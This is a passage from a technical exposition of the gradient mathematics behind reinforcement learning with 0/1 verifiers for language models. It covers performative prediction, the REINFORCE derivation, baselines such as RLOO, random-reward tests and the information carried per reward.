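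Since $\theta$ appears in two places, the product rule gives a gradient with two terms. Write $q_\theta(z)$ for the probability of $z$:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z q_\theta(z)\,\ell(z;\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_z q_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)}_{\text{loss term}} + \underbrace{\sum_z \ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta(z)}_{\text{distribution term}}$$

The loss term describes how the loss changes on the data as they are now. The distribution term describes how the data change.

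When data shift, the usual remedy is to retrain. The developer collects data under the current model, improves the model as if the data distribution were fixed, deploys the result and repeats. Each round uses only the loss term. The process may settle at an equilibrium, a value of $\theta$ that is the best choice for the data it produces (called a stable point in the literature on performative prediction). Drusvyatskiy and Xiao prove that if the data distribution depends weakly enough on $\theta$, and under standard smoothness and convexity conditions, ordinary stochastic gradient methods find the equilibrium about as efficiently as if the distribution had been fixed at its equilibrium form from the start. The shift in the data only adds an error to each step, and the error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium.

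The equilibrium may still not minimize the expected loss, because it only makes the loss term zero, while an optimum requires the sum of both terms to be zero. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives a small example. With its two constants set to 1 and 0.5, the loss is $\theta z$, and $z$ is normally distributed with mean $\theta + 0.5$. The expected loss is therefore $\theta(\theta + 0.5)$, which has its minimum of $-0.0625$ at $\theta = -0.25$.

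With the distribution frozen, the gradient is the mean of $z$, $\theta + 0.5$. Gradient descent that uses only this term continues until the mean is zero, at $\theta = -0.5$. That is twice the optimal value, and the expected loss there is 0, no better than at $\theta = 0$. At the true optimum, the loss term is $0.25$ and the distribution term is $-0.25$, so a method that uses only the loss term would move away from it. Minimizing the frozen loss completely in each round is worse, because if $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1, the solution alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

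An equilibrium can even be the worst possible choice. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct such a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. With convenient numbers, the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$ and the data $z$ always equal $0.75\,\theta$. Retraining on frozen data multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 in each round, so $\theta$ converges to 0. Substituting $z = 0.75\,\theta$ gives the true loss, $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$.

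For a 0/1 verifier, the loss is $-R(x, y)$, which doesn't contain $\theta$, so the loss term of the gradient is zero and the whole gradient comes from the distribution term. If we freeze the distribution of traces, the average reward is the same for every $\theta$, so every policy is an equilibrium, even one that never solves a problem. In supervised learning on a fixed dataset, the gradient has only the loss term.

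The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between learning, which is doing better on current data, and steering, which is moving the data to where the loss is lower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner worry about steering because their data come from people, whose behaviour a powerful platform might push in a profitable direction. In these terms, RLVR is entirely steering, but the data it moves are the model's own outputs.

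The distribution term is the hard part of performative prediction because the bank doesn't know how its customers will react. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), finding the optimum usually means exploring the entire relation between models and the data they bring about. Izzo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the data follow a known type of distribution and using the differences between past deployments to estimate how its parameters shift. None of this is necessary with a language model, because the distribution $Q_\theta$ is the policy. The software can compute the log-probability of any single trace, and its gradient, exactly, although it can't do so for all traces.

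### The derivation

The aim is to rewrite the gradient as an average over traces that the model samples:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) && (1)\\
&= \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) && (2)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} && (3)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) && (4)\\
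&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Bigl[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Bigr] && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 defines the pass rate. Line 2 moves the gradient inside the sum, which is valid because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many traces. The reward is constant with respect to the parameters, so it factors out of the gradient, leaving the distribution term from above with the reward in place of the loss. Line 2 is exact, but it has $10^{50{,}000}$ terms, too many to add up. As Shen and colleagues point out, it also doesn't have the form of an expectation under the policy, so sampling from the policy can't estimate it directly.

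Line 3 fixes this by multiplying and dividing by the probability of the trace. The division is safe because the model computes its token probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly 0. Line 4 uses the rule that the derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$. Line 5 writes the sum as an expectation, since each term is weighted by the probability of its trace.

The gradient of the log-probability is called the score function. To compute a REINFORCE estimate of the pass rate's gradient, the software samples a trace, computes its score and multiplies it by the reward. A single estimate may be far off, but the average over all possible samples equals the true gradient because of the division in line 3. A trace with probability 0.001 turns up only about once in a thousand samples, but its score is the gradient of its probability divided by 0.001, so it contributes the correct amount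 in the long run.

The derivation requires the probabilities to vary smoothly with $\theta$. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) stresses that the reward need not be differentiable or even continuous, so a program that compares two strings can serve as the reward. The estimator has higher variance as a result, because it uses only the reward's value and no information about how the reward would change if the trace were slightly different.

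Some problems allow either the score function or the pathwise derivative. In the example from Izzo and colleagues, each data point is $\theta + 0.5$ plus random noise, which varies smoothly with $\theta$, so both methods work. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes both for problems of this kind. Schulman and colleagues note that the score function tends to have higher variance when both apply. The ordinary pathwise derivative isn't available for sampled tokens and a yes-or-no verifier.

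The full objective $J(\theta)$ averages pass rates over prompts. The distribution of prompts doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $J$ is the average of the gradients of the individual prompts' pass rates.

Training software differentiates a loss, so programmers give it one whose negative gradient is the REINFORCE estimate. They compute $-R(x,y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the sampled traces and differentiate it with the rewards held constant. Schulman and colleagues call this a surrogate loss. At the parameters that produced the samples, its gradient equals on average the gradient of the negative pass rate, but its value is not the negative pass rate and can go up while the model improves. After an update, the old traces come from a slightly different policy than the current one, so the formula needs a correction to apply to them.

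### Tokens, tools and other inserted text

Like the log-probability of a trace, its score is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A model produces each term when it computes the probability of the next token, so the software needs nothing extra to get the score of a whole trace. Plain REINFORCE gives every term in the sum the same weight, $R(x,y)$.

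Often the model doesn't write all of the text. It may send a query to a search engine or run a program, and the software inserts the result before the model continues. Let $o_k$ be the $k$-th inserted passage, and let $h$ stand for everything that precedes a given token or passage. If the tool returns $o_k$ with probability $P(o_k \mid h_k)$, the log-probability of the complete text is

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) + \sum_k \log P(o_k \mid h_k).$$

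The search engine's probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the second sum is zero and the score includes only terms for the tokens that the model wrote. Shen and colleagues derive this for a general environment, where the probabilities of the starting state and of the transitions drop out for the same reason. The developer doesn't need to know $P$, since running the tool samples from it. The REINFORCE formula still holds even though a task with tools is no longer a single bandit choice.

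The inserted text still affects the gradient indirectly, because later tokens depend on it, but the software has to leave the inserted tokens out of the sum. They are easy to include by mistake, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including a page that a search engine returned. The extra terms would not average to zero, because the page didn't come from the policy. They would train the model to predict the tool's output in successful traces, which isn't the objective.

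The cancellation fails if the other party's probabilities depend on $\theta$. For example, the model being trained might also play the user in a simulated conversation, with the same parameters. The score must then include the user's tokens, because an update also changes how the user behaves.

### The score has mean zero

The probabilities of all traces add up to 1, whatever the value of $\theta$. If we differentiate this fact and apply the same trick as before, we get

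$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The same argument works for a single token given the text before it, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens also add up to 1.

One consequence is that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since the constant multiplies something whose average is zero. This is what allows methods to subtract a baseline. Another is that the gradient is a covariance, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) observes. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, and here the second part is zero:

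$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \operatorname{Cov}\left(R(x,y),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right).$$

So if a small increase in a parameter shifts probability towards traces that are correct more often than average, the gradient for that parameter is positive. If every trace is correct, the reward doesn't vary and the covariance is zero, as it should be when the pass rate can't rise further. Individual updates with plain 0/1 weights are still not zero, because each one changes the parameters in a direction that makes the sampled trace more likely, and these changes cancel only on average.

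### Correct and incorrect traces

When the reward is always 0 or 1, the expectation in line 5 simplifies further. Let $g_+$ be the mean score of the correct traces and $g_-$ the mean score of the incorrect ones, and write $p$ for the pass rate, assuming that it is neither 0 nor 1. Incorrect traces contribute nothing to the expectation. Correct traces occur with probability $p$ and contribute their score, so

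$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\, g_+.$$

Dividing both sides by $p$ gives $g_+ = \nabla_\theta \log p$, a result that Davis and Recht derive directly. If we sample until we have a fixed number of correct traces and then do ordinary supervised learning on them, the average update is $g_+$, so this procedure does gradient ascent on the logarithm of the pass rate. For a given prompt, the average REINFORCE update points in the same direction but is scaled by $p$.

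A second form brings in the incorrect traces. The mean score over all traces is zero, so $p\,g_+ + (1-p)\,g_- = 0$, and therefore $g_- = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,g_+$. The difference between the two means is

$$g_+ - g_- = g_+\left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{g_+}{1-p}.$$

Multiplying by $p(1-p)$ gives $p\,g_+$ again, which is the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-).$$

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, call the difference $g_+ - g_-$ the gradient gap. It equals the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

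For a single prompt, $g_+$ and $-g_-$ point in the same direction. Incorrect traces alone would therefore be enough to find the direction that increases $p$ fastest, because $\nabla_\theta\, p = -(1-p)\,g_-$. Although a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one, any probability the wrong traces lose must go to the right ones. The equivalence holds for exact averages over all traces. With a small sample, the estimates from correct and incorrect traces can differ a great deal.

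The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a pass rate of one half and falls to 0 as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. If the scores are bounded, the gradient also falls to 0, so a prompt that the model solves once in a million attempts has a gradient close to zero even though its pass rate has a lot of room to improve.

These formulas describe an infinitely small step, but real updates are larger. Suk and Duan follow the log-odds of success on a single prompt through a series of updates. To a first approximation, each update raises the log-odds by its step size times the component of the gradient gap in the direction of the step. If that component stays above some positive value and the steps are small enough, the failure rate shrinks exponentially.

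They also construct a problem in which every update has a positive component along the gap, yet the pass rate falls at each step and converges to zero because the steps are too large. The fall is a second-order effect. If scores vary more among the incorrect traces than among the correct ones, a large step makes some incorrect traces much more likely, and this can outweigh the average loss for incorrect traces. The example is artificial, but it shows that following an unbiased gradient does not guarantee a higher pass rate.

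### The two-method problem worked both ways

The two-method problem has few enough traces that we can compute everything. Suppose the model has three parameters, all logits, which are the raw numbers it turns into probabilities. For a choice between two options, a logit $u$ gives the first option the probability $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, whose derivative is $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$. Let $u$ be the logit for choosing A in the first step, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the logits for succeeding in the second step after A and after B. The corresponding probabilities are 0.25, 0.8 and 0.2.

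The pass rate is

$$p = \sigma(u)\,\sigma(v_A) + \left(1 - \sigma(u)\right)\sigma(v_B),$$

and we can differentiate it directly:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial p}{\partial u} &= 0.25 \times 0.75 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.1125\\
\frac{\partial p}{\partial v_A} &= 0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.04\\
\frac{\partial p}{\partial v_B} &= 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.12
\end{aligned}$$

REINFORCE uses the scores. The derivative of $\log \sigma(u)$ is $1 - \sigma(u)$, and the derivative of $\log(1 - \sigma(u))$ is $-\sigma(u)$. The score for $u$ is therefore 0.75 if the model sampled A and −0.25 if it sampled B. The scores for the second step's logits are computed the same way, except that a trace has a score of 0 for the logit of the method it didn't use.

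| Trace | Probability | Reward | Score for $u$ | Score for $v_A$ | Score for $v_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | 0.20 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, fails | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B, succeeds | 0.15 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, fails | 0.60 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.2 |

Multiplying probability, reward and score and summing each column gives $0.20 \times 0.75 - 0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.1125$ for $u$, $0.20 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ for $v_A$ and $0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.12$ for $v_B$. These are the same three numbers as before, although this calculation did not differentiate the reward. Without the rewards, each column averages to zero, as in $0.15 \times 0.8 - 0.60 \times 0.2 = 0$ for $v_B$.

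The 0/1 forms also agree. The correct traces have a mean score of (0.321, 0.114, 0.343), and multiplying this vector by 0.35 gives the gradient. The incorrect traces have a mean score of (−0.173, −0.062, −0.185). Multiplying the difference between the two means, (0.495, 0.176, 0.527), by $0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.2275$ gives the same gradient, up to rounding.

The largest component of the gradient is for $v_B$, the logit for carrying out the worse method. The model uses B three quarters of the time, so getting better at B currently raises the pass rate slightly more than switching to A does, and three times as much as getting better at A. Adding the gradient to the three logits raises the pass rate from 0.350 to 0.379, mostly through the changes in $u$ and $v_B$.

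A single-sample estimate can differ a lot from this average. With probability 0.15 the model picks B and succeeds, giving the estimate (−0.25, 0, 0.8). An update on this trace alone makes the model less likely to choose A, the better method. The expected update still makes A more likely, because successes with A are more frequent and each one moves $u$ three times as far as a success with B.

### Rewards that contain the parameters

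So far the reward has not depended on $\theta$. If it does, as in $R_\theta(x,y)$, the loss term from the general problem comes back:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

Plain REINFORCE treats the reward as a constant and omits the second expectation. The resulting gradient can be badly wrong when the reward depends on the probability the model gave its own answer.

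Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, studied such a case with a small model that takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. These probabilities should be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A standard measure of this is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. It seems natural to sample an option $a$ with probability $p_a$, set $r_a$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if not, and give a reward of $1 - (r_a - p_a)^2$.

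Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 to the right option and 0.3 and 0.2 to the two wrong ones. The right option gets a reward of $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$, and the wrong ones get $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$ and $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. The least likely wrong answer gets the highest reward because a low probability for a wrong answer is a good forecast. REINFORCE then makes that answer more likely, which makes the forecast worse.

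For the right option's logit, REINFORCE keeps a gradient term of −0.045 and omits one of +0.16. The true gradient is their sum, +0.115, so the omission reverses the direction of the update. Yuan proves that under plain REINFORCE with this reward, the expected change in the right option's logit is never positive. With only two options, both answers always earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing.

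In Yuan's experiment, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 11.1% on questions about the sentiment of film reviews, with answers on an ordered scale, and from 50.5% to 4.4% on an unfamiliar set of questions about star ratings. Accuracy on questions about what a user wants hardly changed (95.6% to 94.8%). This was a single training run, but the algebra predicts the direction of the damage. Differentiating the Brier score directly, as an ordinary loss on the sampled option's probability, avoided the collapse, as did plain REINFORCE with the 0/1 reward $r_a$.

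A reward of $r_a - p_a$ also avoided it, even though it contains $\theta$ too. Here the term that REINFORCE keeps happens to be the gradient of something useful:

$$\sum_a (r_a - p_a)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a (r_a - p_a)^2.$$

Following the incomplete gradient reduces the Brier score summed over all options, which is lowest when the right option has probability 1. The complete gradient would be worse here because, with two options, the expected value of $r_a - p_a$ is highest when the right option has probability 0.75, and a method that included the missing term would stop there. Whether omitting a term does harm depends on what the remaining term optimizes.

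Omitting the gradient of the reward sometimes makes no difference, even when the reward depends on $\theta$. To keep the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, developers may subtract a penalty of $\lambda\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because the penalty contains $\theta$, the full gradient includes the term $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$, which REINFORCE omits. This term is zero because it is a multiple of the mean score, which is zero.

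Yuan's result also doesn't apply to a model that states its confidence in words. If a trace ends with "14, and I am 80% sure", the 80% is part of $y$. A program can compute the Brier score from the text and the correct answer without using the model's probabilities, so the reward contains no $\theta$, and REINFORCE gives the complete gradient.

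## Estimating the gradient from a few traces

The REINFORCE formula averages over every trace the model could write, but in a training round the software has only the few it has sampled. Take a group of $N$ traces for one prompt, and write $R_i$ for the reward of trace $i$ and $s_i$ for its score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The simplest estimate of the gradient is the average

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\, s_i.$$

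Each term has expected value $\nabla_\theta\, p$, so their average is an unbiased estimate for any group size, even a single trace. The traces are independent, so the variance of $\hat g$ is the variance of a single term divided by $N$. To estimate the gradient of the full objective $J$, the software averages $\hat g$ over the prompts in the batch. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this average is unbiased only if the prompts are a random draw from the training distribution.

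In the two-method problem, the true gradient for $u$, the logit for choosing method A, is 0.1125. A single trace gives an estimate of 0.75 if the model picks A and succeeds (probability 0.20), −0.25 if it picks B and succeeds (probability 0.15), and 0 otherwise. The variance is

$$0.20 \times 0.75^2 + 0.15 \times 0.25^2 - 0.1125^2 = 0.109.$$

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is 0.33, about three times the gradient. With a group of 16 traces it falls to 0.083, and the estimate still has the wrong sign in about 6% of groups.

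### Subtracting a baseline

Much of this noise comes from the fact that plain 0/1 weights reinforce every correct trace in full and ignore every incorrect one. A baseline $b$, subtracted from the reward, changes this without changing the average. If $b$ is independent of the trace, the expectation of the product $b\,s$ splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\,s\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,s\right] - \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}[s] = \nabla_\theta\, p - \mathbb{E}[b] \cdot 0 = \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

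The baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, on earlier rounds or on other traces, but it must not depend on the trace whose reward it adjusts. In the extreme case, $b = R$, every estimate would be zero.

A natural choice is the pass rate, 0.35 in the example. The estimates for $u$ then become:

| Trace | Probability | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
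| A, succeeds | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.4875 |
| A, fails | 0.05 | 0 | −0.2625 |
| B, succeeds | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.1625 |
| B, fails | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0875 |

Both columns average 0.1125. With the baseline, a failure with B, which is the most common outcome, moves the model slightly towards A instead of leaving it unchanged. The baseline also reduces the variance from 0.109 to 0.047, so getting the same precision without it would take 2.3 times as many traces.

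The pass rate is not the best possible baseline, however. The variance is a quadratic function of $b$, with its minimum at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

which is the success rate with each trace weighted by its squared score. For $u$ this gives 0.65 and a variance of 0.030, because the rarer method A has the larger scores and also the higher success rate. But the best value differs between parameters. It is 0.2 for $v_A$, the logit for succeeding with method A, and 0.8 for $v_B$. A single baseline for the whole trace is therefore a compromise, and the pass rate has the advantage that a group of traces already provides an estimate of it.

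### RLOO and the group mean

RLOO estimates the pass rate separately for each trace, from the rewards of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The software samples the traces independently, so $b_i$ is independent of trace $i$ and the proof above applies. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes RLOO as an unbiased, low-variance estimate of the gradient of the expected 0/1 reward.

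It is simpler to subtract the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, from every reward. That mean includes the trace's own reward, so it isn't independent of the trace, and the proof fails. The damage turns out to be trivial. The total reward of the group is $N\bar R = R_i + (N-1)\,b_i$, and rearranging gives

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{N-1}{N}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

If the rewards in a group of four traces are 0, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the correct trace a weight of 1 and each incorrect trace a weight of −1/3. Using the group mean as the baseline gives weights of 3/4 and −1/4. Each is 3/4 of the RLOO weight, so the update points in the same direction but is a quarter shorter. In a group of 16, it is about 6% shorter.

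A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. Han and Hu therefore regard RLOO as practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* tells practitioners to expect RLOO to be slightly cleaner than GRPO but not fundamentally different. With a fixed group size, however, changing the mean can't by itself make RLOO cleaner, so any real difference between the two methods must come from other parts of GRPO.

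The factor is the one that appears in elementary statistics, where the sample variance has $N-1$ in the denominator and not $N$. The gradient is the covariance between reward and score, and RLOO is the usual unbiased sample covariance. Because the deviations $R_i - \bar R$ add up to zero, subtracting the average score $\bar s$ as well makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,s_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(s_i - \bar s).$$

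Plain REINFORCE estimates the same covariance but leaves the reward uncentred, relying on the fact that the true mean score is exactly zero.

Estimating the baseline from a small group adds some noise of its own. For $u$, the standard formula for the variance of a sample covariance gives these values:

| Traces in the group | No baseline | RLOO | True pass rate as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0546 | 0.0511 | 0.0234 |
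| 4 | 0.0273 | 0.0163 | 0.0117 |
| 16 | 0.0068 | 0.0032 | 0.0029 |

With two traces, RLOO is hardly better than no baseline. With 16, its variance is only 8% higher than if we knew the pass rate.

### Rewards of −1 and +1

Some developers give a wrong trace a reward of −1 and a correct one +1. The reward is then $2R - 1$, and the gradient of its expected value is twice that of the pass rate. Once we subtract the group mean or the RLOO baseline, the constant cancels and every weight is exactly twice its value under 0/1 rewards, which is equivalent to a factor of two in the learning rate.

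Without a baseline, −1/+1 rewards behave differently from 0/1 rewards because they also make the model less likely to write the incorrect traces it sampled. Halving the −1/+1 reward gives $R - 0.5$, so using −1/+1 rewards is the same as using 0/1 rewards with a fixed baseline of 0.5 and twice the learning rate. That baseline lowers the variance for $u$ from 0.109 to 0.034, but raises it for $v_A$ from 0.0064 to 0.0084.

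The pass rate mostly determines whether a fixed baseline of 0.5 helps. If the size of the score has little to do with the reward, the variance is roughly proportional to $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$, which is $p$ with no baseline, 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5, and $p(1-p)$ with the pass rate as the baseline. Below a pass rate of 0.25, rewards of −1 and +1 therefore give a noisier gradient estimate than rewards of 0 and 1. At a pass rate of 0.01, the variance is about 25 times as large, because nearly every trace gets a weight of −1 and the updates mostly cancel out. Subtracting an estimated pass rate avoids this extra noise with either pair of rewards.

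### A test with random rewards

Suppose a program ignores the trace and decides the reward by flipping a coin. All policies then have the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. The expected REINFORCE estimate is also zero, because $\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = 0$. Individual updates are still not zero, so accuracy will change a little in any single run, but its average over several runs should stay flat.

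Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used this to test four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which they trained on the MATH dataset. Two of the algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, follow the gradient of the expected reward. REBEL fits the change in two traces' relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards. Both passed the test, since accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with real ones. PPO and GRPO failed because accuracy changed considerably with random rewards. The direction of the change was inconsistent, and GRPO improved the model in one run but made it worse in another that differed only in the random seed.

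*Spurious Rewards* prompted the test by reporting, as Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote it, that random rewards raised the same model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, by 21.4 percentage points, and that rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.6 points. According to *Spurious Rewards*, GRPO has a bias that amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning in the style of a Python program without running any code, and it performs better when it does. Training on spurious rewards increased the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often did not improve models from other families.

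Oertell and colleagues attribute the effect to shortcuts such as clipping and normalization. They also tested a two-armed bandit whose arms had the same average reward. Training with REINFORCE produced no preference for either arm, but GRPO shifted the policy towards whichever arm was more likely at the start, so the effect doesn't depend on language.

Normalization by the standard deviation can't produce this drift by itself. If the rewards are unrelated to the traces, then so are the weights, under any formula that computes them from the rewards. The expected update is then the average weight times the mean score, and the mean score is zero as long as the traces come from the current policy. Clipping is the more likely cause. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on one batch, and they stop raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set percentage since the trace was sampled.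 With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so clipping favours tokens that are already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes this explanation, but treats it as an open question whether clipping supplies any useful learning signal, and notes that published findings on random rewards conflict.

Some of the reported improvement probably has little to do with the algorithm. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports signs that Qwen2.5 had already seen widely used benchmark problems during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards brought steady improvement over the original model, but random or incorrect rewards did not.

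These objections concern what the gains mean for reasoning. They don't make PPO and GRPO accurate estimators of the gradient, because a consistent change under random rewards shows a departure from the gradient, whatever causes the change. However, a method can pass this test and still depart from the gradient when the rewards are real. For example, dividing by the standard deviation would pass when the traces come from the current policy, but with real rewards it changes how much each prompt counts.

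### Prompts that provide little signal

Once we subtract the group's mean reward, a group whose traces are all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing to the update. For a pass rate $p$ and a group of $N$ traces, this happens with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. When the pass rate is 0.01 and the group size is 16, about 85% of groups are all incorrect. An even chance of at least one success takes 69 traces.

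The estimate is still unbiased, because the other groups compensate on average for those that contribute no gradient. With one success among 16, RLOO gives the correct trace a weight of 1 and the others −1/15 each, so a difficult prompt contributes nothing in most rounds and occasionally a large, noisy update. If groups with no gradient become more common and the task can't be made easier, *What Broke & Why* recommends discarding them and sampling other prompts until the batch is full. This saves computation on updates but also changes how much weight each prompt gets.

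| Pass rate | Groups of 16 that are all right or all wrong | $p(1-p)$ | Information per mark, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 0.001 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.090 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.228 | 0.93 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.250 | 1 bit |

The values are the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so a prompt the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

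The exact gradient also shrinks at these extremes, which Razin and colleagues described in 2023 for rewards in general. They showed that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the reward barely varies among the model's own replies, even if those replies are poor. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-Aware Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for 0/1 success. They write the gradient with the pass rate as its baseline and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its factors:

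$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p\| = \left\|\mathbb{E}\left[(R-p)\,s\right]\right\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(R-p)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2} = S\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Here $S^2$ is the mean squared length of the score. A gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ can therefore raise the pass rate by at most

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\beta\alpha}{2}\right) S^2\, p(1-p),$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the two-method problem, $S^2$ is 0.3475. With a learning rate of 1, and leaving out the small correction for $\beta$, the limit is 0.079. The actual gain was 0.029.

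At low pass rates, the gain from a small step is usually smaller than this bound suggests. Since $\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)(g_+ - g_-)$, the gain is about $\alpha\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$. If the gap between the mean scores of correct and incorrect traces stays the same size, lowering the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the gain by a factor of more than 600, but the bound by a factor of only 25.

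Xu and colleagues use the bound to choose training problems. The policy they train decides how to combine calls to GPT-4o-mini for each problem, rather than writing solutions itself. Over six passes through 210 MATH problems, their system solved 43% of them every time, 31% sometimes and 26% never. They then sampled problems in proportion to an estimate of $p(1-p)$ and gave extra attempts to those never solved. Accuracy on the training problems reached 74.3%, compared with 59.5% when the system went through all problems equally. On the hardest group, it rose from 8.7% to 34.8%. Sampling by $p(1-p)$ would select these problems less often, so the extra attempts probably account for most of that gain.

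A mark also carries little information. Before the verifier runs, the uncertainty about a 0/1 mark is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is at most 1. Running the verifier can't tell us more than that, whether the trace has ten tokens or 10,000. A batch of 512 traces, the size *DeepSeek-R1* used, brings at most 512 bits, or 64 bytes, of information about which traces are correct. At a pass rate of 0.01, it brings about 41 bits. By comparison, if a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, simply showing it that answer provides 6.6 bits. The traces themselves add nothing from outside, unless they include the output of a tool, because the model wrote them. This limits how fast training can find out what is correct, though a bit about success on a difficult task may be worth far more than a bit about the next word on a web page.

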